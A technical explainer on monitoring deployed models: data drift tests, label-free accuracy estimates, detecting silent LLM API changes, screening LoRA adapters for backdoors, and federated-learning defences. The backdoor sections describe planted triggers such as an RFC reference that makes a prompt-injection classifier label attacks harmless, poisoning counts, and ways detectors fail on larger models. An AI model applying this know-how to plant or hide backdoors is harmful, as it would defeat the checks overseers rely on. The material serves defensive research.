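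Suppose the same percentages came from only 100 emails. PSI is still 0.047, but chi-square falls to 5.18, and the firm can no longer rule out chance. PSI measures the size of the change, while chi-square measures the strength of the evidence for it, which grows with the number of emails. In a large enough sample, even a trivial change is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with samples of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would rebuild a model because of such a small change.

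A change with a low PSI can still matter. In the example, the reviewers' workload has risen by half. du Pisanie and colleagues propose measuring the size of a change by a weighted average of the changes in each category, and suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. For these shares the average is 0.19, so the change is significant by this measure but not by the PSI rule of thumb. The firm would do better to base its threshold on the consequences, for example by setting the alarm at 13% if that is the largest share of the mail its reviewers can handle.

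Small windows cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, PSI averages roughly (number of bins − 1)/(number of cases), which is 0.18 with ten bins and 50 cases. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring without any drift and set the alarm at 0.2. With 50 cases a day, PSI exceeded 0.2 on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it exceeded 0.2 on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it never did.

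Singh's other false alarm figures are harder to trust. The KS test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30, although 30 tests at a 5% level should produce about 1.5. The paper also concludes that using a stricter threshold to correct for testing many variables reduces false alarms, but its tables give identical counts with and without the correction.

Instead of using fixed thresholds, the firm can simulate its own, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe. It draws a random sample from the reference shares, with as many emails as it is testing, and calculates the sample's PSI. It repeats this thousands of times and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the samples exceed. For the three outcomes above, the threshold would be about 0.06 with 100 emails and 0.0006 with 10,000.

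### How well the tests work

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods of detecting shifts in images, a task that had no established good practice at the time. The researchers took handwritten digits and small photographs, then added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class or made tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the images and gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 images.

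The best method overall used the outputs of an ordinary image classifier. It ran a KS test on the probability of each of the ten classes, with a stricter threshold to account for running ten tests. It detected 47% of shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000, compared with 36% and 72% for tests on raw pixels. Theory had shown that this works for label shift if the classifier is good enough, but the researchers were surprised that it also worked for other changes.

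When the researchers used only the predicted class instead of the probabilities, detection fell to 22% with 100 images and 57% with 10,000. A firm whose provider returns only labels is therefore at a disadvantage. Even with 10,000 images, the best method missed faint noise 90% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that inputs can change while the outputs keep the same distribution, so they didn't offer the method as a defence against attackers.

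One of the alarms came from unaltered data. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits differ, largely because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes). This difference did not noticeably harm the classifier.

Kore and colleagues tested similar methods on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after it in an Ontario hospital system. A model that looked for 14 conditions kept a stable AUC throughout. An MMD test on the images and the model's outputs together detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. In simulated shifts, the same test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

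The COVID-19 alarm could still be correct despite the stable AUC, because the model had never been trained to recognise the new disease and an average over 14 older conditions would not reveal that. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, another study of chest X-rays, treats as separate questions whether the data have changed, whether the change affects the task and whether it makes the model worse.

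A general test for change answers only the first of these questions, so it raises many unnecessary alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to flag dangerous requests. After the model is updated, such a classifier may start to flag many harmless requests. A general test for change detected most of the damaging updates but also raised alarms for about half of the harmless ones.

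The paper also tested a more direct check, which uses a trusted set of harmless requests to estimate the share that the classifier now flags. This too detected most of the damaging updates. A check on AUC missed most of them, because AUC measures only how scores rank, and the ranking can stay the same while the scores all drift past the threshold. The equivalent direct check for the spam filter is to keep a set of legitimate emails and measure the share that each new version blocks.

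### Monitoring errors once the answers arrive

If the firm learns which emails really were spam, it can monitor the filter's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), published in 2004, processes labelled emails one at a time. After i emails with an error rate of p, the standard deviation of that rate is s = √(p(1 − p)/i). DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

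Suppose the filter has made 50 errors in 1,000 emails, its best result so far. Then p is 5% and s is 0.69 percentage points, so the warning line is at 6.4% and the drift line at 7.1%. If the error rate on new mail jumps to 15%, p + s crosses the warning line after about 70 emails and the drift line after about 160. If the jump came after 10,000 emails at a 5% error rate, p + s would take about 450 emails to cross the drift line, because p averages the new errors with many more earlier results.

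EDDM, a later version, counts the cases between one error and the next. At a 5% error rate, errors are on average 20 emails apart, and at 10% they are 10 apart. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, this makes EDDM quicker to detect gradual changes but less sensitive to sudden ones.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) deals with the dilution by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the average error in the older and newer parts of the window. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it signals drift and drops the older part. When the error rate is stable, the window grows, so ADWIN can detect smaller changes.

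These methods need prompt and representative labels. If users take a month to report mistakes, detection takes at least a month. Users also seldom report mistakes in the spam folder, so the firm could have someone label 200 randomly chosen emails a week, including some from that folder. At a 5% error rate, the weekly estimate would have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show a rise to 6% but enough to show a rise to 15% clearly.

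### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the main methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data. One of them, importance weighting, gives more weight to old labelled cases of the kinds that have become more common. Suppose the filter is right on 96% of English mail and 80% of Portuguese mail, and Portuguese makes up 5% of the reference. Overall accuracy is then 95.2%. When the Lisbon office raises the Portuguese share to 20%, each old Portuguese email counts four times and each English one 0.84 times. The estimate falls to 92.8%, without anyone having to label new emails.

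Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. The simplest uses the average confidence as the estimate, so an average confidence of 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Neural networks are often overconfident, and more so on unfamiliar data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) corrects for this with labelled reference data. If the filter was right on 95% of the reference emails, ATC finds the confidence level that 95% of them exceeded. If only 88% of this week's emails exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

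*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared such estimates on artificially altered photographs, using a measure of accuracy for each class. Estimates from raw confidence were off by 40 percentage points on average. Rescaling the confidence to fit the reference data reduced the error to 22 points. ATC reduced it to 17 points, or 8.5 with a separate threshold for each class. An estimate with even the smallest of these errors could reveal a collapse in accuracy but not the loss of a few points.

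All these methods assume that P(Y|X) has not changed, so they fail under concept drift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model is always right until the correct answers change at random for a fixed share of cases, whatever the input. If that share is 20%, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, but the distributions of the inputs, the model's outputs and its confidence stay the same. Only new labels can reveal the loss. The pill emails are a realistic case, because the filter still classifies them as spam with the same confidence.

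### Detecting changes behind an interface

A firm that rents a language model also has to check whether the model itself has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced update, a provider's published evaluations may describe a different model from the one its customers use. Changes can also be accidental or malicious. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. Its developer blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

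The simplest check uses a probe set, a fixed collection of requests that the firm sends repeatedly. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. If 12 of 400 requests change, the share is 3%, and someone should review those 12. This measure misses right answers that become wrong, so the firm also has to score the content.

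Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model can give different results on two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures this noise first. In its example, a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning. With 1,000 answers from each version, that would be 4 misaligned answers against 9, a difference chance could easily produce.

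The tests described above also work on generated text. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the KS test to numerical features of two collections of text to decide whether the same model wrote both. Model equality testing (MET) applies MMD to the responses themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares the provider's responses with those of a trusted copy of the declared model that the auditor runs, so it only works for models the auditor can obtain. The test's prompts resemble ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise them and route them to the declared model.

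Token probabilities are cheaper to monitor than long responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these log probabilities. The values fluctuate with the provider's hardware and the other requests on the server, so the researchers repeat the request and average each token's values. They use the mean absolute difference between these averages and the reference averages as the test statistic, and calculate the p-value with a permutation test.

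They tried the method on 290 altered copies of five open models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. The costs are for a year of hourly checks at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model:

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the advantage in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is very large. Small LoRA adapters were hard to detect with any of the methods. After one training step, an adapter had changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. Another limitation is that the researchers could get log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) that they could reach through OpenRouter, a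 gateway to many providers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes in a model from its output tokens alone. It uses prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model choose its most likely token, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but a tied prompt sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and then one of the two tokens stops appearing.

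B3IT finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. It then samples each kept prompt 50 times as a reference. A later check sends five of these prompts three times each. On altered open models, B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best alternative that used only text reached 0.88 for $67.

A rough calculation gives B3IT's false alarm rate, which an AUC does not show. If two tokens are exactly tied, three samples will all be the same token a quarter of the time, which looks the same as a broken tie. With a single prompt, an alarm that fired whenever one of the tokens was missing would therefore have a false alarm rate of 25%. If five tied prompts behave independently, all five will give uniform replies by chance in about one check in 1,000. When the researchers monitored commercial services, they also required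 a change to last at least four days.

They found 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model by an entirely different one. The earlier study of log probabilities found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in just over four months. It counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level, because hourly tests at an ordinary threshold would regularly produce false alarms. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details. The false alarm rate of both methods on real services is therefore unknown.

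These alarms also fire for harmless reasons, such as new graphics processors, and can miss faults that affect only some requests. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the responses of its Claude models for weeks before anyone noticed. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a B3IT check of 15 requests would include two or three faulty responses on average, probably too few to stand out.

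### Backdoors that nobody triggers

Suppose the spam filter has the odd-phrase backdoor described earlier but otherwise behaves exactly like a clean filter. Until someone sends the phrase, both filters give the same scores and make the same errors on the same mail. KS, PSI and MMD depend only on inputs and outputs, DDM on errors, and ATC on confidence, so all five give the same results for both filters, however large the window.

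The training that plants a real backdoor can also slightly change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. If a provider's model acquired a backdoor after the firm had recorded its reference, log probabilities might reveal that the model had changed, but the alarm would look the same as one for a routine update. Chauvin and colleagues list backdoors among the changes that their log-probability method should detect, but they did not test any.

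A probe set can expose the backdoor only if it contains the trigger phrase. If one email in a million contains the phrase, a probe set of 10,000 ordinary emails has a 1% chance of including it. Monitoring the share of mail delivered may also miss an attacker who uses the backdoor, because one extra delivery a day among 10,000 emails changes that share by 0.01 percentage points, far less than it varies from day to day.

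## Screening a model or adapter by its weight statistics

A backdoor that nobody triggers may never show up in a filter's results, but the filter's parameters must contain it. Suppose the firm replaces its spam filter with an open language model and downloads an adapter for sorting mail. Even if the firm knows nothing about the adapter's training data or publisher, it can measure the adapter's weights and compare them with those of clean adapters.

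### From weights to a score

The firm first calculates the weight difference, ΔW, for each matrix that the fine-tuning changed. For an adapter, ΔW is BA. For a complete fine-tuned model, the firm needs the exact version of the base model that was fine-tuned, because if it subtracts another version, ΔW will also include every difference between the two versions.

An adapter may alter nearly 200 matrices, and each ΔW may have a million entries, so the firm next reduces each ΔW to a few statistics. Most of these are calculated from singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple channels, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. Each channel has a singular value, which measures its strength. In a LoRA adapter of rank 8, each ΔW has at most eight channels.

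Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use five statistics:

- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and it measures the total size of the change.
- The largest singular value, σ₁, is the strength of the strongest channel.
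- The top share is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values.
- Spectral entropy is −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is channel j's share of that sum. It is 0 if one channel does everything and ln r if r channels are equally strong.
- Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher if a few entries are far larger than the rest. For 98 zeros, a 1 and a −1, it is 50.

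Two sets of five singular values show how the statistics differ. Kurtosis is missing from the table because it depends on the individual entries of the matrix.

| Statistic | (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of singular values | 8 | 8 |
| Largest singular value | 4 | 2 |
| Top share | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.47 | 3.74 |

The first set has one dominant channel, as might be expected from a backdoor that ties one trigger to one response. Doubling every entry of ΔW would double the norm and the largest singular value but leave the top share, entropy and kurtosis unchanged. The norm therefore depends heavily on how long and how fast the adapter was trained, while those last three describe the shape of the change.

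A norm of 4.47 is suspicious only if clean adapters usually have lower norms. The firm therefore standardises each statistic by subtracting the average for clean adapters and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose clean adapters have an average norm of 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an average top share of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standardised norm and top share are about 3.35 and 4 for the first set, and −0.3 and −1 for the second.

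A classifier combines these values into one score. Logistic regression, a common choice, multiplies each value by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum s to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With coefficients of 1 and a constant of −4, the first set scores 0.97 and the second 0.005. In practice, the classifier learns its coefficients from labelled examples of clean and poisoned adapters. A firm with only clean examples can instead choose one statistic and flag any adapter whose value exceeds the highest value among the clean examples.

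### The TrojAI competition

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a large test of such methods in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its evaluators trained clean and backdoored models for a series of rounds, each with its own tasks and types of trigger. They published some of the models with labels and kept the rest secret.

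Research teams uploaded their detectors as self-contained programs, and NIST ran them against the secret models on machines without internet access. The teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and use the results to tune their next attempt, so NIST held back another set of models to check for overfitting. Later rounds came with fewer labelled models, and some came with only one clean model and one poisoned one.

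One detector, from a team at the research institute ICSI, computed norms, singular values and simple summaries such as the mean and maximum of the weights, then passed them to a classifier. It had the following results:

| Round | Task of the models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 |
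| 15 | Natural language | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The detector separated the models almost perfectly in two of the three malware rounds but missed much of the difference in the third, so a good result in one round guarantees little about the next.

Cross-entropy penalises wrong probabilities, especially confident mistakes. A detector that always gives a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69. In the last malware round, the ICSI detector did worse than that, even though its AUC, which measures how well it ranks the models, was well above chance. A firm could use such a detector to decide which adapters to examine first, but should not reject an adapter because the detector gives it a 95% chance of being poisoned.

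Screening a model by its weights is much easier when the firm knows the base model, because a detector can examine how the weights differ from that base. This comparison isn't possible when each model starts from its own random weights. TrojAI's evaluators trained models from scratch wherever they could, partly because fine-tuned models were too easy to screen.

Another TrojAI method applies logistic regression directly to the weights rather than to summary statistics, using the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean models from poisoned ones. Subtracting a reference model's weights raised the method's AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 on an early object-detection round. Subtraction made no difference in two reinforcement-learning rounds. On the object-detection models of round 13, the method did no better than chance with or without subtraction,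 although the best other detector reached an AUC of 0.93.

Individual weights are also hard to compare across models trained from scratch, because the weight in row 5, column 12 may have a different role in each model. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, reorders a network's weights without changing what it computes. Singular values avoid this problem because reordering a matrix's rows or columns does not change them.

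The researchers solved this problem for the linear method by sorting the weights in each layer by size. On small image classifiers with random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one type of network and from 0.44 to 0.90 for another. Sorting could lower the AUC on fine-tuned models, because their weights were already aligned and sorting discarded their positions. For one architecture, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80, although a separate result for that whole round shows no loss.

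With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, the ICSI detector became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes, especially if the model's ordinary task is simple and leaves much of its capacity unused. They also warn that the comparison mixes several effects, because larger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from, and the models also differed in architecture.

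The programme concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models with a reference set. As models grew, trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, became the more successful approach, but it requires much more computation. The programme's report describes the detection of backdoors in large language models as unsolved.

It also lists problems that would affect the firm at any model size. Unusual but harmless weights cause false alarms, and compressing a model can create or hide suspicious patterns. A classifier needs a varied collection of clean and poisoned models, which somebody has to train. Unlike trigger inversion, weight analysis produces only a score, so an engineer deciding whether to reject an adapter has no trigger to test.

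### A perfect result on adapters

LoRA adapters should suit weight analysis because they are small and come with a known base model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested weight analysis on adapters for three language models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They used the four matrices of layer 21's attention block, the part of the layer that combines information from different words. They computed five statistics for each matrix, giving 20 numbers per adapter.

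For each model, the researchers trained 400 clean adapters on eight datasets, including mathematics, programming and film reviews. They also trained 100 poisoned adapters with one of two triggers, the rare string "cf" or the ordinary phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of these adapters' training data. They trained the classifier on 80% of the clean and poisoned adapters and used the rest to set its threshold. For all three models, it correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in the test set.

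No single statistic would have achieved this. The researchers measured how well each one separated the adapters, averaged over the four matrices:

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Top share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

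The researchers adjusted these AUCs to count separation whether poisoned adapters had higher or lower values of a statistic, because the direction can differ between models. A rule such as "high kurtosis is suspicious" may therefore hold for one base model and fail for another.

The test was easier than the firm's problem because the poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers and poisoning rates as the ones used for calibration, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The result shows that the classifier can recognise new copies of familiar attacks, but it wasn't tested on a new attack. The paper also gives the tasks for the clean adapters but only the triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower range of tasks, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the task.

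The paper also does not report how often the planted triggers worked, so some of the adapters with 1% poison may have had no functioning backdoor. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent, which could mean thousands of false alarms on a site with hundreds of thousands of adapters. The researchers assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker could try to spread the change over more channels.

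### The same test on a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* studies adapters that label requests to a chatbot as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to take control of the chatbot. To plant the backdoor, the researcher put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, in front of some prompt injections and labelled them harmless. Adding 25 such examples to the 546 clean ones was enough to make the trigger work every time on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The credential-stealing backdoors described earlier needed at least 750 examples, probably because flipping a label is much easier to learn.

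The adapters altered 196 matrices in the attention and MLP blocks of all 28 layers. For each matrix, the researcher calculated the Frobenius norm of ΔW and divided it by the square root of the number of entries to make matrices of different sizes comparable. The standard deviation of these 196 values was the best statistic. It rises if poisoning enlarges ΔW more for some matrices than for others.

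On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this statistic separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones (AUC 1.000). The clean values ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, so the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. Calculating the statistic took less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor.

It is also doubtful that the statistic measures the backdoor itself. Two further adapters, trained with only three and five poisoned examples, also exceeded the highest clean value, although the trigger did not work on either. Perhaps the model has to change its weights more to fit labels that contradict the rest of its data. If so, a few honest labelling mistakes could have the same effect, but the paper did not test this.

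The researcher repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC fell to 0.645, meaning the poisoned adapter had the higher value in only 49 of the 76 pairs of one clean and one poisoned adapter. None of the 19 weight statistics exceeded 0.70. Using the best one, the average norm in the MLP blocks, only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters could be detected without flagging a clean one. The backdoor was easier to plant in this model, where 15 poisoned examples made the trigger work 96% of the time, compared with 31% on the smaller model.

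The statistic failed on the larger model because the random seed affected it more than the poison did. Poisoning raised it by only about a quarter of its standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model. Whether clean or poisoned, all adapters trained with one seed had values between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 0.00001), and all those trained with another had values between 6.14 and 6.38.

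More clean adapters would help the firm estimate this variation better but would not remove it. If the firm trained its own adapters, it could use the same seed each time and might then see the effect of poison. It can't control the seed of an adapter from a stranger, because the stranger has already chosen it.

### Why the two adapter studies disagree

The two studies also reached opposite conclusions about which statistics reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found most of the signal in the shape of the change and little in its size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that norms, which measure size, separated the adapters best on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while several measures of how far one channel dominates had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64.

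The second paper concludes that backdoors do not concentrate in a few channels, but its results are less clear. Spectral entropy in the MLP blocks was lower in the poisoned adapters, with an AUC of 0.917, and low entropy is a form of concentration. The disagreement about norms is harder to resolve, but four differences in design could have contributed to it.

The most obvious is the space available to the backdoor. According to the first paper, its adapters changed only four matrices in a single layer, so the whole backdoor had to fit there. In the second study, the backdoor could spread over 196 matrices, and the average norm of each type of matrix rose by only 0.4% to 2.9%. Most adapters shared online change many layers, so the second design is more realistic.

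The studies also examined different parts of the model. The first left out the MLP blocks, where the second found the largest increases. An experiment on one poisoned adapter in the second paper supports this finding. Replacing the output of one type of MLP matrix in four neighbouring layers with the output from a clean adapter cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same with a type of attention matrix never brought it below 47%.

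A third difference is the behaviour the attackers planted. In the first study, the trigger made the model write "HACKED", a word it would otherwise hardly ever produce. On Llama, the researchers listed the words that the strongest channel of one matrix promoted most. With 5% poison, a word beginning with "HACK" was usually in the top five, while clean adapters had none in the top 20. Teaching the model a new word may need a dedicated channel, whereas the trigger in the second study only made the model choose between two labels it already used.

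The choice of clean adapters probably matters most to the firm. In the second study, all of them were trained on the same 546 examples with the same settings, so their values differed by less than 3% and a small increase stood out. The clean adapters in the first study came from eight tasks, and adapters for mathematics and for film reviews probably differ in norm by much more than 3%, which would hide any increase due to poison. The adapters on a public site are at least as varied, so a threshold on norms might fail there even for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

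Neither study calculated both sets of statistics on both kinds of adapter, so we don't know how much each of these differences matters. Until someone makes that comparison, a firm has no good reason to rely on size or shape alone.

### Testing behaviour with probe phrases

The second study also tested the adapters' behaviour. For the spam filter, the equivalent test would be to put a candidate phrase in front of known spam and count how much of it the filter then delivers. The researcher put each of 21 phrases in front of 60 known prompt injections and measured the share of injections that the adapter labelled harmless. The phrases included the trigger, other references to internet standards, references to other technical standards, and random rare words.

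The test uses the average of these shares and how far the highest share is above it. A large gap means one phrase has an unusual effect, while a high average means many do.

| Poisoned examples | Highest share | Average share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, either statistic separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones, even when the researcher removed the exact trigger from the list. The exact trigger wasn't needed because the model had learned a broader one than the attacker taught it. After training with 50 poisoned examples, references to other RFCs activated the backdoor 96% of the time, but references to different standards in the same format did so only 17% of the time. The model had therefore learned to react to "RFC" rather than to technical references in general.

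When the researcher removed every phrase containing "RFC", the gap found 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the average found 26. The missed adapters all had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few to make the trigger reliable.

Unlike the weight statistic, this test transferred to other models. With the threshold from the smaller Qwen model (a gap of 0.025), it flagged all six poisoned adapters on the 7-billion-parameter model and all three on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It raised no false alarms, but the researcher tested only one clean adapter on each of those models, so there is much better evidence that poisoned adapters exceed the threshold than that clean ones stay below it.

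In a later result from the same paper, with a longer list of 45 phrases, a clean adapter for the original Qwen model had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold. With 60 test requests, each changed answer adds 0.017 to a phrase's share, so two changed answers on one phrase can be enough to raise an alarm. The more phrases the firm tries, the more likely one of them is to cross the threshold by chance. The firm should therefore set the threshold with the same phrases and test emails that it will use later.

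The choice of phrases is the main weakness of the test. Trained on the same data, Llama learned a different trigger. It reacted to phrases starting with "per", including the nonsense "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", and much less to other references to RFCs. When the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the Qwen model reacted only to close variants of it. With none of those variants on the list, the gaps for the three poisoned adapters were between 0.019 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for the clean one. The average did slightly better, but only two of the three adapters clearly exceeded its threshold.

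The firm also has to know which wrong answer an attacker would want. For a spam filter, the attacker usually wants spam labelled "legitimate". An adapter for a general assistant could do many kinds of harm, and the firm would need a separate way to recognise each.

### What to recalibrate

Which statistic works can depend on the base model. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the spread of the norms had an AUC of only 0.556, while their average perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest one time in 20 by chance, and the researcher tried 19 statistics, so the perfect result may be partly luck. The firm should choose a statistic using one group of adapters and check it on another.

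The same applies to a new size of the same model, as the two Qwen models showed. Even on one model, the threshold depends on the adapter's rank. The following values are for the spread of the norms on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, in units of 0.0001:

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 |

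The statistic separates poisoned adapters from clean ones at every rank, but a threshold of 1.052 would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. An adapter normally comes with a settings file that gives its rank, so the firm can choose the right threshold automatically.

Other parts of the training recipe are harder to match. The clean reference adapters should change the same matrices as the adapter being examined and do a similar task. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* kept the training length and the choice of matrices fixed, so it doesn't show how much these affect the threshold. Longer training or a higher learning rate would probably raise the norms of clean adapters too. Unless the publisher discloses these settings, the firm can't tell whether a high norm comes from poisoning or from longer training.

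To test whether the method works for its own case, the firm could train 20 or 30 clean adapters on its own mail, with different seeds and a realistic range of settings, and then plant several kinds of backdoor in further copies. If poisoning shifts a statistic by several times its standard deviation among the clean adapters, the statistic is worth using. If the shift is smaller than one standard deviation, as with the larger Qwen model, the firm should rely on probe phrases instead and keep adding new kinds of phrase to the list.

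## Checking updates from many contributors

A firm that downloads one adapter has one set of weight changes to examine. When ten firms train a spam filter together, the server receives ten sets each round and must decide what to do with each one before the next round begins.

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current shared model to all contributors or a random selection of them. Contributor i trains the model on its local data and returns an update gᵢ, its new parameters minus the ones it received. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them with more weight on contributors with more data, and adds the result to the shared model. The contributors can be a handful of organisations or, as with Google's Gboard keyboard, a very large number of phones.

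A plain average offers no protection. Suppose nine firms want to raise a parameter by 1 and the tenth wants the average to be −1. It only has to send −19. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighting of the updates can withstand even one contributor who may send anything. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for such contributors.)

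### What the server can see

In the basic scheme, the server can measure each update's size, compare it with the others, and test the shared model with and without it. The server doesn't have the emails behind the update, so it can't check directly whether a strange update comes from strange mail.

Updates can leak information about the data, so some systems hide them with secure aggregation. In a common version, each pair of contributors agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose firms A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter. A and B agree on 700, A and C on 120, and B and C on 350. A sends 2 + 700 + 120 = 822, B sends 3 − 700 + 350 = −347, and C sends 4 − 120 − 350 = −466. Each number looks random, but they add up to 9, the correct total.

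The server now has only the total, but the checks described below all need individual updates. It can still measure the size of the total and test the new shared model on trusted mail. If the model has become worse, the server can discard the whole round, but it can't tell which firm was responsible. As a compromise, the firms' updates can be masked within small groups, so that the server sees one total per group and can at least find the suspicious group. Alternatively, each firm can prove cryptographically that its hidden update is below a size limit, which takes extra computation.

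### Update norms

An update's norm, ‖gᵢ‖, measures its total size. The simplest defence sets a limit τ and shrinks any longer update to that length:

gᵢ ← gᵢ × min(1, τ/‖gᵢ‖)

With ten equally weighted firms and a limit of 1.2 on the norm of each update, no firm can move the shared model by more than 0.12 in one round. This limits the damage a firm can do but doesn't identify which firm is responsible. To raise an alarm, the server also needs a rule for which norms are unusual.

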